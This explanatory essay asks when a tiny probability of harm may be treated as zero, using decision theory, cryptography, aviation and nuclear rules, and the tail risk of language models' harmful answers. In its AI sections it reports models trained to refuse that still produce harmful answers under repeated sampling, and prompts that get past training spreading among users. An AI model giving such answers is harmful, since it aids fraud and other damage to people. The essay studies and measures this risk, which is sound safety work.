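# When a small probability of harm can be treated as zero

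## What does it mean to treat a small probability as zero?

A negligible probability is a probability above zero that someone proposes to treat as zero in a decision. Almost everyone treats some probabilities this way. Aircraft designers, nuclear regulators and the agencies that control toxic chemicals follow rules that set a threshold, a probability below which they may ignore an event. A risk small enough to leave out of a decision is called a de minimis risk, after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose under uncertainty, disagree about whether any such threshold is rational. Developers of AI systems face the same problem, because a system that fails on a tiny fraction of requests may still fail many times a day if it answers billions of them.

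*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request, on 313 requests that they should refuse. The requests came from a public test set, and one asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. The models' makers had trained all five to refuse such requests, and most of the models looked safe when judged on one answer per request. But when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, one of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three quarters of the requests.

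Suppose that for one such request the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million, and that an engineer at the company says "it won't answer that". She could mean any of four things:

- The model cannot give a harmful answer to this request.
- The probability of a harmful answer is exactly zero.
- No harmful answer will ever appear in practice.
- The people deciding whether to release the model may leave harmful answers to this request out of account.

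If the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million, the claims of impossibility and of exact zero are both false. Whether a harmful answer will ever appear depends on how often people send the request. If ten people send it before the company retires the model, there will almost certainly be no harmful answers, but if a billion do, there will be many. The claim about the release is about a decision, so its support has to come instead from the stakes, the alternatives and the effort needed to investigate. That claim could be correct even though harmful answers are possible, or wrong even though none ever appears, if the stakes were high and the company was lucky.

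An event can have probability zero and still be possible. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, a paper in the philosophy of probability, gives the usual illustration. A dart lands on a board at one of infinitely many equally probable positions. If each position had some positive probability, however small, the probabilities of a finite number of them would already add up to more than one. So each position has probability zero, yet the dart lands on one of them. Many philosophers have wanted to reserve zero for the impossible, a requirement called regularity. To do so they need infinitesimal numbers, and even then a regular probability must sometimes differ between a set of points on the board and the same set after a rotation. Engineers can mostly ignore this dispute because their small probabilities are ordinary positive numbers. Their usual mistake is to start thinking of a small positive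 probability as zero.

### Believing zero and acting on zero

Suppose the engineer gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the model ever answers this request harmfully. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If someone starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Users could send her a thousand transcripts of harmful answers, and she would have to attribute every one to forgery or a logging fault. Suppose a colleague starts at one in a million instead, and such a transcript is 10,000 times as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One transcript raises the colleague's probability to about 1%, and a second, independent of the first, raises it to about 99%.

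A bet can also test whether someone believes a probability is zero, and *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* sets out this test as one of the arguments for regularity. On the standard definitions, a person whose degree of belief in an event is zero will accept a bet in which she loses something of value if the event occurs and gains nothing if it does not. Someone who has only left harmful answers out of this month's staffing plan would refuse that bet, because she treats the probability as zero in one decision without believing that it is zero.

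Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives an example of treating a small probability as zero. A person wants to know how likely rain is at a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. She gives New York and Boston 48% each and Los Angeles 4%, and she puts the chance of rain in those cities at 70%, 90% and 10% respectively. The full calculation gives 77.2%. If she drops Los Angeles and treats New York and Boston as equally likely, she can just average 70% and 90% to get 80%, which is close enough for deciding about an umbrella. She still assigns Los Angeles 4%, and could include it again if she were about to buy a plane ticket.

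Learning that a mistake would be serious is what usually prompts such a reversal, as in Staffel's other example. Someone tells a friend that the bus will get her there at six, and then learns that it would be very bad to arrive late. She stops taking the timetable for granted and starts to think about delays. Staffel observes that nobody can run a full expected-value calculation to find out which possibilities are safe to ignore, since that would take more effort than ignoring them saves. People have to rely on a simpler cue, which can fail. An organisation has the same difficulty, and its staff also change. If it keeps the original estimate on file, a later team can reopen the question when the product or its users change. If the file contains only the words "not credible", the organisation has come close to believing that the probability is zero.

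### Ignoring a risk and accepting it

Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* describes a cook who finds an ingredient missing and wonders whether to drive to the shops. He considers the time, the effort, and whether the shops are open. He does not consider that he might cause a fatal crash on the way, although he would not call it impossible. A second cook might estimate the chance of a crash, multiply it by how bad a death would be, weigh the result against a better dinner, and decide to drive. Both cooks make the same trip, but the first has ignored the risk, whereas the second has considered and accepted it.

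The difference shows when circumstances change. If the road ices over, or the missing ingredient turns out to be a garnish, her calculation changes and she may stay at home. He left the risk of a crash out of his decision, so something must bring it to his attention before he would reconsider.

Expected utility theory, which tells a rational agent to pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value, has room only for the second cook. For an action A it adds up, over every possible outcome O, the probability of the outcome given the action times its utility, that is, its value to the agent:

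EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

Smith points out that this formula has no way to drop a term. Any outcome with a positive probability goes into the sum, and if its utility is extreme enough, it can determine the result. A de minimis rule therefore has to come from outside the theory. One can defend it as a shortcut for people with limited time or, as Smith does, try to build a different theory that includes it. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) deny that a threshold has any place in a theory of how people ought to decide. Smith defines a de minimis risk as one that an agent *may* ignore, which leaves her free to count it.

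Whipple's *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* compares a de minimis rule to a policeman who does not stop a driver for going one mile per hour over the limit. The limit still applies, but the officer has more important things to do. Whipple suggests thinking of de minimis risks as too low a priority to regulate rather than as acceptable, because calling them acceptable raises the question "acceptable to whom?" Whipple also notes that a formal rule could look to the public like official approval of risks that regulators had previously only let pass.

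How honest it is to describe a threshold as setting priorities depends on what the threshold does in the procedure. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) counts as a de minimis test any step that checks whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold and makes the choice depend in some way on the result. Under this definition, an agency may permit everything below the threshold and ban everything above it. It may permit what is below and study the rest, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. Or it may analyse every case but leave improbable outcomes out of the analysis. An agency that permits whatever falls below the threshold has accepted those risks on behalf of the people who bear them, whatever word it uses. An analyst who leaves an improbable earthquake out of a calculation has ignored that outcome, but the calculation may still come out against the project on other grounds.

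### One in a million per what?

The probability of a harm depends on the period over which it is measured. Adler distinguishes a person's chance of getting cancer over a lifetime from the chance of getting it in a given year. American agencies usually state cancer thresholds over a lifetime, while flood planners use annual probabilities. The "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any single year. Over a seventy-year life, a lifetime risk of one in a million is about one in seventy million a year, so comparing a lifetime figure directly with an annual one introduces an error of a factor of about seventy.

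A probability can also be the difference between two others. In Adler's example, Jim has a 1% chance of cancer without exposure to a toxin and a 1.01% chance with it, so exposure adds 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Both 1.01% and 0.01% correctly describe Jim's risk, but a threshold of one in a thousand would treat the increase as zero, but not the total.

For machines, the probability of harm is often given per hour of operation or for a whole fleet. For a language model, it can be given per answer, per conversation, per user over a year, or for all the answers a company serves in a day. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, counted in the same unit as the probability. If a part fails once in 100 million flight hours and the fleet flies ten million hours a year, the airline should expect about one failure a decade. In an example from Angell and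 colleagues, a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce on average one harmful output a day. A user who sends one request and the company that answers all of them can therefore have good reason to treat the same probability differently.

The size of a harm matters as well as its frequency, because expected harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, then summed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one answer in a million does $100 of damage and one in a billion does $10 million. The first failure adds a hundredth of a cent to the expected harm per answer, and the second adds a cent, a hundred times as much. Treating any probability below one in a hundred million per answer as zero would keep the $100 failure in the analysis and drop the $10 million failure, which accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

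### Where a language model's small probabilities come from

A language model writes its answer one word piece at a time, a word piece (or token) being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes, the model computes a score for every piece in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) gives the formula. For a piece i with score zᵢ,

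softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any number is positive, so in exact arithmetic softmax never gives a piece a probability of zero. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) makes the same argument. In a toy vocabulary of three pieces, "Sorry" might have a score of 5, "I" a score of 2 and "Sure" a score of −10 at the start of an answer to a dangerous request. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 95.3%, 4.7% and three in ten million. However far training lowers the score of "Sure", its probability will shrink without reaching zero.

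The program then picks a piece using a decoding rule. In plain sampling, it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) presents greedy decoding as the simplest strategy. Under this rule, the program always takes the most probable piece, here "Sorry". Each request then has only one answer, so the probability that this answer is harmful is either zero or one, and the only remaining uncertainty is which requests people send. Greedy decoding does not make a model safe, since each of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested gave a harmful greedy answer to at least one request.

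In truncated sampling, the program discards the improbable pieces, rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one, and draws from those. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a formula that assigns every discarded piece a probability of zero, and describes two common ways to choose the cut. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable pieces. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of pieces whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share of the total. In the toy vocabulary, top-k with k = 2 and top-p at 99% both discard "Sure". *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls such pieces "unreachable". Their probability is exactly zero because the program prevents them from being drawn.

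Each zero that truncation produces applies only to one piece of text at one position. Truncation is usually meant to keep unnatural words out of the text, and it doesn't take harm into account. An answer that begins with "I" can become dangerous fifty pieces later, even if every piece has a probability well above the cutoff. Truncation makes many strings of text impossible, but someone would have to check whether it makes every harmful one impossible.

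### One string or a class of answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each taken given the pieces before it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls this the chain rule. If an answer has 200 word pieces, and each had probability one half when the program drew it, the probability of that exact answer was one half to the 200th power, or about 6 in 10⁶¹. No engineering threshold is anywhere near that low. Yet the program did produce this answer, and otherwise it would have produced another, quite possibly just as improbable. A polite refusal of the same length can have the same probability.

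(Strictly, some answer appears only if the program stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) constructs a model whose chance of stopping is positive at every step but falls so quickly that it may write for ever. A limit on length takes care of that.)

A rule that let the company ignore any *string* with a probability below one in a billion would let it ignore almost everything the model writes, apart from very short answers. The rule should instead apply to the total probability of a class of outputs, such as all harmful answers. Suppose that at each of 200 steps the program chooses between two equally probable pieces, which gives about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible answers. If one in a million of them is harmful, there are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁴ harmful answers. Each is extremely improbable, but together they have a probability of one in a million.

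Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if a judge, itself a trained model, scores it 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The per-query harm probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given request is harmful by this definition. It depends on the judge and the cut-off as well as the model, and a stricter judge would give a higher probability for the same outputs. It also depends on how broadly the class of harmful answers is defined. Someone who split the class by topic, then by method, then by wording could bring the probability of every part below any threshold without changing how many harmful answers users receive.

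## When does a small probability stay negligible after many repetitions?

Splitting a year of service into single requests has much the same effect as splitting the class of harmful answers. Each request can look safe enough to ignore even though the year is almost certain to contain a harmful answer.

Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to one request, and n the number of requests. One request passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, these probabilities multiply, and all n requests pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is the remainder:

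P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). This gives a more convenient form:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is also the expected number of harmful answers. If p is one in a million and users send a million requests, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Out of many such batches, about 37% would contain no harmful answer, 37% exactly one, 18% two, and 8% three or more, for an average of one per batch. After five million requests, the expected number is 5 and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. The expected number and the chance of at least one are nearly equal only when np is far below 1.

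If harmful answers help fraudsters, each one adds to the losses, so a company should look at the expected number of harmful answers. If a single answer could help someone start an epidemic, the company should look at the chance of giving at least one.

In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, first published in 1843, Cournot (2019) calculates how many throws of two dice give an even chance of at least one double six. The chance on each throw is 1/36, so he solves (35/36)ᵐ = 1/2 and gets m ≈ 24.6. A double six is therefore more likely than not within 25 throws, but not within 24. For any small probability p, the chance of at least one occurrence reaches one half after about 0.69/p trials. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, that is about 693,000 requests.

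### Two billion requests a day

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, claims more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Suppose that a service of this size answers 2 billion requests a day, or 730 billion a year, and that the company wants the chance of any harmful answer in a year to be at most 1%. Then e^(−np) must be at least 0.99, so np can be at most 0.01005, and

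p ≤ 0.01005 / (7.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴

That is about one harmful answer in 73 trillion requests. Other values of p give these results for the same exposure:

| Probability per request | Expected harmful answers a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 730 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0007 | 0.07% |

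Aviation regulators use a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for the worst failures. Here, the same probability per answer would mean two harmful answers a day. The permitted probability also shrinks as the service grows. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, and at 10 billion requests a day the permitted probability would fall to 2.8 in 10¹⁵. Nobody could confirm such a small probability by sampling answers one at a time, so researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller tests.

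Requests differ in risk. If request i has probability pᵢ of going wrong, the chance that none goes wrong is the product of all the terms 1 − pᵢ, which for small probabilities is close to e^(−Σpᵢ). The formula therefore still works with the average probability in place of p. But a very small group of requests can account for most of that average. Suppose that one request in ten million has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have none. The average probability is then one in a billion. At two billion requests a day, this gives two harmful answers a day on average, all from about 200 requests. A company that could recognise those 200 would do better to work on them than on the rest.

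### When failures are correlated

All users of a given language model share the same trained model, so its failures are unlikely to be independent. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past the model's training, thousands of people may copy it the same afternoon.

Take a million requests again, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The chance of at least one depends on how the failures are related:

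- If exactly one request in the million always fails, and only which one is random, the chance is 100%.
- If the requests are independent, it is 63%.
- If the requests fall into a thousand groups of a thousand, and each group fails or passes as a whole, it is about 0.1%.
- If all the requests fail together or none does, it is one in a million.

The expected number of harmful answers is 1 in every case, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. By the union bound, the probability of at least one harmful answer is at most np, so an engineer who knows p can use this limit without knowing how the failures are correlated. In the deployment example, a per-request probability of 10⁻¹⁴ keeps the yearly probability of any harmful answer below 1%, whatever the correlations.

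Clustering makes a bad year less likely but worse. Whether that is better overall depends on the harm. A bank could probably refund one defrauded customer a month more easily than a thousand at once, even if the long-run average were the same.

Risk accumulates differently when every copy of the model shares a hidden defect. Suppose a new release has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes one answer in 10,000 harmful, and that without the defect no answer is harmful. The probability of harm from any single request is again one in a million. But the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 1% after a million requests and still 1% after a trillion, where the independence formula would give practically 100%. The first harmful answer would show that the release has the defect, and at 2 billion requests a day the company should then expect 200,000 harmful answers a day until it withdraws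 the release.

Correlation causes the largest errors in calculations that multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose three filters check every answer and each misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If they miss independently, all three miss the same harmful answer one time in a billion. Now suppose 1% of each filter's misses come from a weakness that all three share, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same examples. The shared weakness alone lets through one harmful answer in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many as if the filters missed independently.

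### Cases where nobody disputes it

Some probabilities are so small that they stay negligible after any feasible number of repetitions. An encryption key is a secret number, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. An attacker who tries 10¹² keys a second for 10¹⁰ years, most of the age of the universe, will try about 3.2 × 10²⁹ of them. Her chance of finding the right one in that whole search is about 10⁻⁹. This assumes that the key was chosen at random from all the possible values. If a faulty program had picked it from only 2⁴⁰ of them, the same attacker could try them all in about a second.

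The air in a room could in principle collect in the left half and suffocate anyone in the right half. Each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, so if N molecules move independently, the probability that all of them are in the left half at any moment is 2⁻ᴺ. For ten molecules that is one in 1,024, and someone who watched for long enough would see it happen. A room of 40 cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ molecules, which makes the probability roughly 10 to the power of −3 × 10²⁶. If the molecules took up a fresh arrangement 10¹² times a second for 10¹⁰ years, the repetition would add only about 30 to that exponent, so the probability would be practically unchanged.

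Repeating a test for prime numbers reduces the chance of error. Encryption software needs very large primes, and proving that a number is prime can be slow, so programs often use the Miller–Rabin test. The program picks a random number, called a base, and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. A composite number, one with smaller factors, passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. The probability that a composite number passes 40 rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Someone who ran this procedure on 730 billion composite numbers a year would expect fewer than 10⁻¹² mistakes a year. As with the filters, multiplying the probabilities requires independence, which the program ensures by drawing a new random base each round. If it always used the same short list of bases, an attacker could construct a composite number that passed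 with all of them.

Engineers can reasonably ignore these risks because they can put a limit on the exposure and they understand why the probability is tiny. Nobody has a comparable argument for the harmful outputs of a language model.

### Counting pairs

Even with perfectly random numbers, it is easy to miscount the opportunities for a failure. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which programs use as a fingerprint for the file. Suppose an engineer stores 2³² files, about 4.3 billion, under 64-bit hashes that behave like random numbers. Two given files get the same hash with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. She mistakenly multiplies this by the number of files instead of the number of pairs, gets about two in ten billion, and concludes that she can ignore the risk.

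She has calculated the chance that some file collides with one particular file. Her system breaks if *any* two files collide, so the number of possible collisions is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The expected number of collisions is then one half, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If she doubles the number of files, the number of pairs quadruples and the chance rises to 86%. With 128-bit hashes, the chance of any collision among the original 4.3 billion files would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

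### Negligible functions

Cryptographers define "negligible" in a way that allows for repetition, and they apply the term to a function rather than a single number. A designer can usually make an encryption scheme stronger by raising its security parameter n, for instance the length of the key, so an attacker's chance of success is a function μ(n). In *A note on negligible functions*, Bellare (1997) describes the aim as making precise the idea of a success probability "too small to matter".

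A function μ(n) is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p(n), such as n² or 5n³ + n, μ(n) stays below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, because it eventually stays below 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and the reciprocal of every other positive polynomial. The function 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n¹⁰¹.

Cryptographers choose polynomials because they treat an attacker as realistic if the work she can do grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Suppose she makes q(n) attempts, where q is a polynomial and each attempt succeeds with probability at most μ(n). By the union bound, her chance of succeeding at least once is at most q(n) × μ(n). To show that this is still negligible, take any polynomial p. The product p(n) × q(n) is also a polynomial, so beyond some point

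μ(n) < 1 / (p(n) × q(n))

and multiplying both sides by q(n) gives

q(n) × μ(n) < 1/p(n)

which is what the definition requires. The attempts need not be independent. MathWiki's *The negligible the noticeable and the overwhelming* uses the same step, multiplying one polynomial by another, to prove that an equivalent definition may ignore constant factors.

No fixed threshold above zero guarantees that a probability below it stays negligible after many repetitions. If the threshold is t, an event with probability t/2 falls below it. But over 2/t independent trials, the expected number of occurrences is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, or a little more if t is large. Choosing a smaller t only raises the number of trials needed.

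The cryptographers' definition applies only in the long run. With a 128-bit key, the negligible function 2⁻ⁿ is 2⁻¹²⁸, which is far larger than 1/n¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, and it stays larger until n reaches about 1,000. Someone choosing an actual key length must still work with specific numbers like those in the guessing example. The developer of a language model has no setting equivalent to n. She could keep adding filters, but a weakness that all of them share would stop the probability of a harmful answer from falling any further.

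### Cournot's principle and Borel's scales

Mathematicians asked when a small probability amounts to impossibility long before cryptographers defined negligible functions. Cournot considered a cone balanced on its tip. This is geometrically possible, but it never happens because so many independent causes can tilt the cone one way or another. He compared it to drawing, blindfolded, the only white ball from an urn that also contains infinitely many black ones. He called an event physically impossible if its probability is infinitely small.

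Taken literally, this idea applies only to infinitely small probabilities, so it doesn't cover one in a million. Other writers applied it to finite probabilities. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the foundations of probability, report that the naturalist Buffon regarded an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain, meaning certain enough to act on. They also distinguish two versions of what later mathematicians named Cournot's principle. In the strong version, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a given trial. In the weak version, such an event will happen very rarely over repeated trials.

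The phrase "in advance" excludes the 200-piece answers of the previous section. Each has a minute probability, and one of them appears every time, but nobody singled it out beforehand. The restriction to one trial is just as important. Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the basis of modern probability theory, included it in his own version of the principle. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) quotes him as saying that one can be "practically certain" that the event will not occur if the experiment is "carried out only once". A company that applied the principle separately to each of its 730 billion yearly requests would conclude that none of them will go wrong. If each request had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, that conclusion would be false for about 730 requests a year. To use the principle properly, the company has to treat the whole year as the single trial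 and "at least one harmful answer" as the event.

Several critics rejected the principle itself. Shafer and Vovk report that Czuber, who wrote an influential German textbook, objected that an event can still happen however small its probability. De Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, agreed that people should act as if very improbable events will not occur, but he thought this followed from the meaning of "probability" and needed no separate principle. That disagreement matters little to someone deciding what to do. The harder problem, which *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* raises about Kolmogorov's wording, is how certain "practically certain" has to be.

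In the lecture *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes*, the French mathematician Émile Borel (1929) discussed the physicist Jeans's example that nobody can say with absolute rigour that water on a fire will boil instead of turning to ice. Borel compared the improbability of ice to that of millions of monkeys, typing at random, reproducing every book in the world's libraries. He concluded that one must act as if probabilities so close to 1 were certainty. By 1939, according to Shafer and Vovk, he had set three levels at which a probability is negligible: 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale.

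Borel explained where the figures come from in a popular book of 1943. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, quotes and summarises the book. The human figure is based on the rate of traffic deaths in Paris, about one per million, a risk that Parisians disregarded when they went out. For the terrestrial figure, he divided the human figure by 10⁹, the world's population to the nearest power of ten. For the cosmic figure, he multiplied 10⁹ observable stars by 10²⁰ possible observations and chose a probability far below one over the product.

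Borel's terrestrial threshold is thus a tolerable overall chance divided by a number of opportunities. If someone will tolerate a chance α of at least one harm over n occasions, the threshold for each occasion is about α/n. With α = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁹, this gives Borel's 10⁻¹⁵, and with α = 1% and n = 730 billion, it gives the limit of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per request. By the union bound, a threshold of α/n keeps the overall chance of harm at or below α even if the harms are correlated.

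The archive's explanation was a response to creationist authors, who had turned 10⁻⁵⁰ into "Borel's law", a supposed theorem that anything less probable can never happen, and used it to argue that life could not have begun by chance. Borel wrote that he was looking for values that are negligible "under certain circumstances". He also thought the probability of life arising was too complex to calculate. Living matter, like a growing crystal, has properties that make some arrangements far more likely than independent random draws would.

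Someone must still choose α and the period it covers before dividing α by n. People can also disagree about which requests to count in n, because each company will naturally count only its own. If ten companies each keep their chance of a harmful answer to 1% a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is nearly 10% in a year and about 63% in a decade.

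## How do engineers and regulators decide that a failure is too improbable to count?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires manufacturers to show that any failure that could destroy an aircraft is "extremely improbable". Its guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. That figure is a tolerable rate of accidents (α) divided by an assumed number of ways in which an aircraft's systems could cause one (n). Aviation regulators chose both values in the 1960s.

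The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule now in force, defines a failure condition as extremely improbable if it is "not anticipated to occur" in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a given type. (A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all flight controls.) The rule gives no number, but the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document without the force of law, describes such a condition as having an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A manufacturer can usually pass with a result up to three times as high. It calculates the average by dividing the number of occurrences it predicts over the whole fleet's life by the fleet's expected total flight hours.

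The permitted probability falls as the harm grows:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Passengers in physical distress, possibly injured | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

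A probability of one in ten million per hour is acceptable for a failure that seriously injures a few passengers, but a failure that destroys the aircraft must be at least a hundred times less likely.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the figure to the British officials who certified Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

- Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
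- Roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so the systems of a new aircraft should cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- An aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so an equal share of 10⁻⁷ for each of them was 10⁻⁹.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different accident rate. He puts it at about four per million hours in the 1970s, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of those accidents, or four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set a target of one per ten million hours and divided it by 100, which gave a limit of one per billion hours. The accident rates in the two accounts differ by a factor of four, but the limit is the same because, in Vincent's version, the regulators chose a round number below the observed rate.

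The British officials assumed there were 100 failure conditions instead of counting them, because checking that all the probabilities together stayed below 10⁻⁷ would have taken too much work. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, each would pass, but its systems would cause crashes at three times the intended rate.

The limit also looks less strict when multiplied by the number of hours flown. Suppose a successful type of airliner flies 100 million hours over its life. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring, which fits the wording of the rule reasonably well. But a hundred such conditions would cause about ten crashes on average. Most conditions on a real aircraft presumably fall well below the limit, and the FAA says that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. The agency has kept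 the figures since Concorde because aircraft designed under the whole procedure have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the procedure but weaker evidence for the number, because the procedure includes another rule that may well matter more.

### Failures that count whatever their probability

A low probability is not enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, because a separate clause of the rule prohibits such designs. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". Suppose a stuck valve could send an airliner into a dive, and the manufacturer calculates the chance of it sticking as 10⁻¹² per flight hour. The design would still break the rule, so the manufacturer would have to add a second valve or change the system so that a stuck valve does less damage.

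This rule makes sense given what engineers can measure. Nobody could run a valve long enough to observe a failure rate of 10⁻¹², so that number would have to come from a theory of how valves fail. But engineers can observe that a valve fails once in 100,000 flights. If two such valves fail independently, engineers can multiply their measured rates to calculate that both will fail on the same flight about once in ten billion flights.

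Multiplying the probabilities of failures requires the failures to be independent, as it did with the three filters in the previous section, and the FAA has written that requirement into its definition of a single failure. Any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as one. If two valves share a power supply and losing power stops both, their failures count as a single failure. So do the failures of two computers that run the same faulty program. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for leaking fluids, local fires, shared sensors, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could disable a part and its backup together.

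The FAA lets manufacturers leave out a single failure in a few cases, such as when "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it simply would not occur. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to show this. They have to explain, from the physics of the part, why the failure cannot happen.

When the FAA drafted a related rule, on system failures that affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted the rule to cover all single failures. The FAA refused the exception, saying that it had never accepted such a showing for a single failure as a general matter and that excluding these failures would reduce safety. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly mention single failures, so the two authorities still differ on this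 point.

### What a manufacturer must do after passing

A backup is no use if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. Engineers call this a latent failure. The manufacturer must eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a crash where that is practical, and otherwise keep them short. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in 1,000. If a backup pump fails once in 100,000 hours, someone or something must check it at least every 100 hours. If the main pump then fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both comes to

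10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Without the checks, the first factor would grow with every flight, and the probability of failure would rise above the calculated value that the FAA approved. The rule therefore makes scheduled checks a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance programme when the safety case depends on them.

If experience in service shows that a failure condition can occur, the FAA will not accept a calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ as proof that it is extremely improbable. The manufacturer also has to justify its data and assumptions, and add a margin where it cannot validate them. Vincent thinks this doesn't go far enough, because there is no systematic process for checking whether the assumptions stay valid over the whole life of an aircraft type, although investigators may re-examine them after an accident. He suggests testing them continuously against the data that modern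 aircraft record in flight.

### Why a safer reactor may ignore less

Nuclear engineers use thresholds to decide which hazards to analyse in detail. Their main tool is a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways in which an accident could happen. Its usual result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core. An external hazard, such as a flood or a meteorite, contributes

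frequency of the hazard × probability that it damages the core if it occurs

A screening criterion is the frequency below which analysts may leave a hazard out of the detailed model. In *Screening of Other External Hazards*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) explain how the American criterion works and why they want to change it. All five authors work for Westinghouse, which designs and sells reactors, and they presented the paper at a conference in July 2026.

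Operators of older nuclear plants can screen out an external hazard if it contributes less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency. Under American guidance, a plant with a total core damage frequency of up to about 10⁻⁴ a year can still use its risk estimates to support voluntary changes. Fiely and colleagues infer that regulators chose 10⁻⁶ because it is only about 1% of that total.

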